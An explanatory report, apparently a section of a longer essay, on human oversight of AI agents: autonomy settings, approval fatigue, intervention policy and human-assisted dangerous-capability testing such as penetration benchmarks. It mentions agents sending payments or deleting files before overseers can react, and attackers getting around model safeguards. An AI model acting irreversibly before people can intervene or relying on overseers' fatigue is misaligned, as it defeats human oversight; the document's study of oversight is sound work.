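Much of the scoring consists of finding particular settings. For example, AutoGen's setting for human input can be "always", "terminate" or "never". With "always", the agent seeks input after every step, and with "never" it doesn't wait for any. Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy score on this attribute.

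The three researchers agreed fairly well overall, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was much lower for actions (0.30), because developers can add their own tools, which are harder to assess. Cihon and colleagues also found that most developers kept AutoGen's default oversight settings, so a toolkit's designers can influence oversight in many products.

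Code inspection can show that an agent will stop for a person, but not whether it asks a sensible question. The application GPT-Academic always consults its user, but it can run any code with unrestricted access, so its safety depends heavily on what the user understands. Cihon and colleagues say their method does not cover users' needs or competence. They also leave open whether an agent that asks for approval after trying several searches is more autonomous than one that asks after every click.

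### Securing the ability to intervene

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) recommended that policy ensure that people can monitor agents and intervene, without requiring them to approve every action. Its usage data give this some support, since experienced users approved fewer actions in advance but interrupted more often. Research on approval fatigue also supports it. If people stop reading requests when they get too many, a law requiring approval of every action could make oversight worse.

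But people who can intervene do not always do so. The drivers who hit the object had their hands on the wheel and could have steered around it. An agent can also send a payment or delete a file before anyone watching understands what it is about to do, when it is too late for an off-switch to help. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from lighter rules, which is a reason to examine the recommendation closely but not to reject it.

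A flexible rule is also harder to enforce. An inspector can look up whether someone approved a payment, but has to run a test to find out whether a supervisor could have stopped it. For example, the inspector could plant harmful actions in otherwise normal runs and measure how often the supervisor stops them in time. Until such tests exist, Singapore's approach of approval for irreversible and high-stakes actions and monitoring for the rest seems a sensible compromise.

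### Testing dangerous capabilities with and without a person

Human involvement also matters when developers test whether a model is dangerous. Companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as their models become more capable. In 2025, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* observed that many of these frameworks base risk thresholds on whether an agent can complete certain tasks autonomously, such as earning money. An agent that fails such a test only because it needs one approval would look safer than one that needs none, even though a user could give that approval in a second.

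In *AutoPenBench*, GPT-4o completed 21% of the penetration tests alone and 64% with a person's help. If a developer had decided to add safeguards once an agent could complete half of the tests, GPT-4o would have reached that threshold only with help. The solo score understated what a skilled attacker could do with the agent. But the 64% probably overstates what a novice could do with it, because the person guiding it may have known the weaknesses in advance.

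Evaluators therefore need to test people of different skill, with and without the agent. Suppose an agent completes 20% of some dangerous tasks alone, and people get these results:

| Person | Without the agent | With the agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5% | 30% | 25 points |
| Expert | 60% | 70% | 10 points |

The solo score of 20% underestimates both the expert's 70% and the novice's 30%. Most of the expert's score comes from the expert's own skill, and the agent adds more to the novice's. There are also usually many more novices than experts. Whether novices are the greater danger depends on how much harm each group could do with the tasks it completes.

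Published tests in 2025 and 2026 cover only parts of the comparison between human-assisted and fully autonomous agents. AISI ran its 2026 cyber range tests without human help and did not measure how much a person would add. Lin and colleagues tested professionals and agents on the same university network, but separately. IMDA describes how Google and Singapore's government tested agents that operate a computer. People took part to oversee the agents and spot unexpected behaviour, not to help them succeed.

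The Knight Institute essay's "assisted evaluation", which increases the help until the agent passes, comes closer. The helper can be a person or another AI, but the essay doesn't specify how much they should know. That is a serious omission for a test of dangerous capabilities, because an expert and a novice could get very different results from the same agent.

Human help adds less to an agent's score once the agent succeeds alone, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on AISI's Zero Energy network. An attacker who lacks expertise may then need little more than access to the model and a way around its safeguards.
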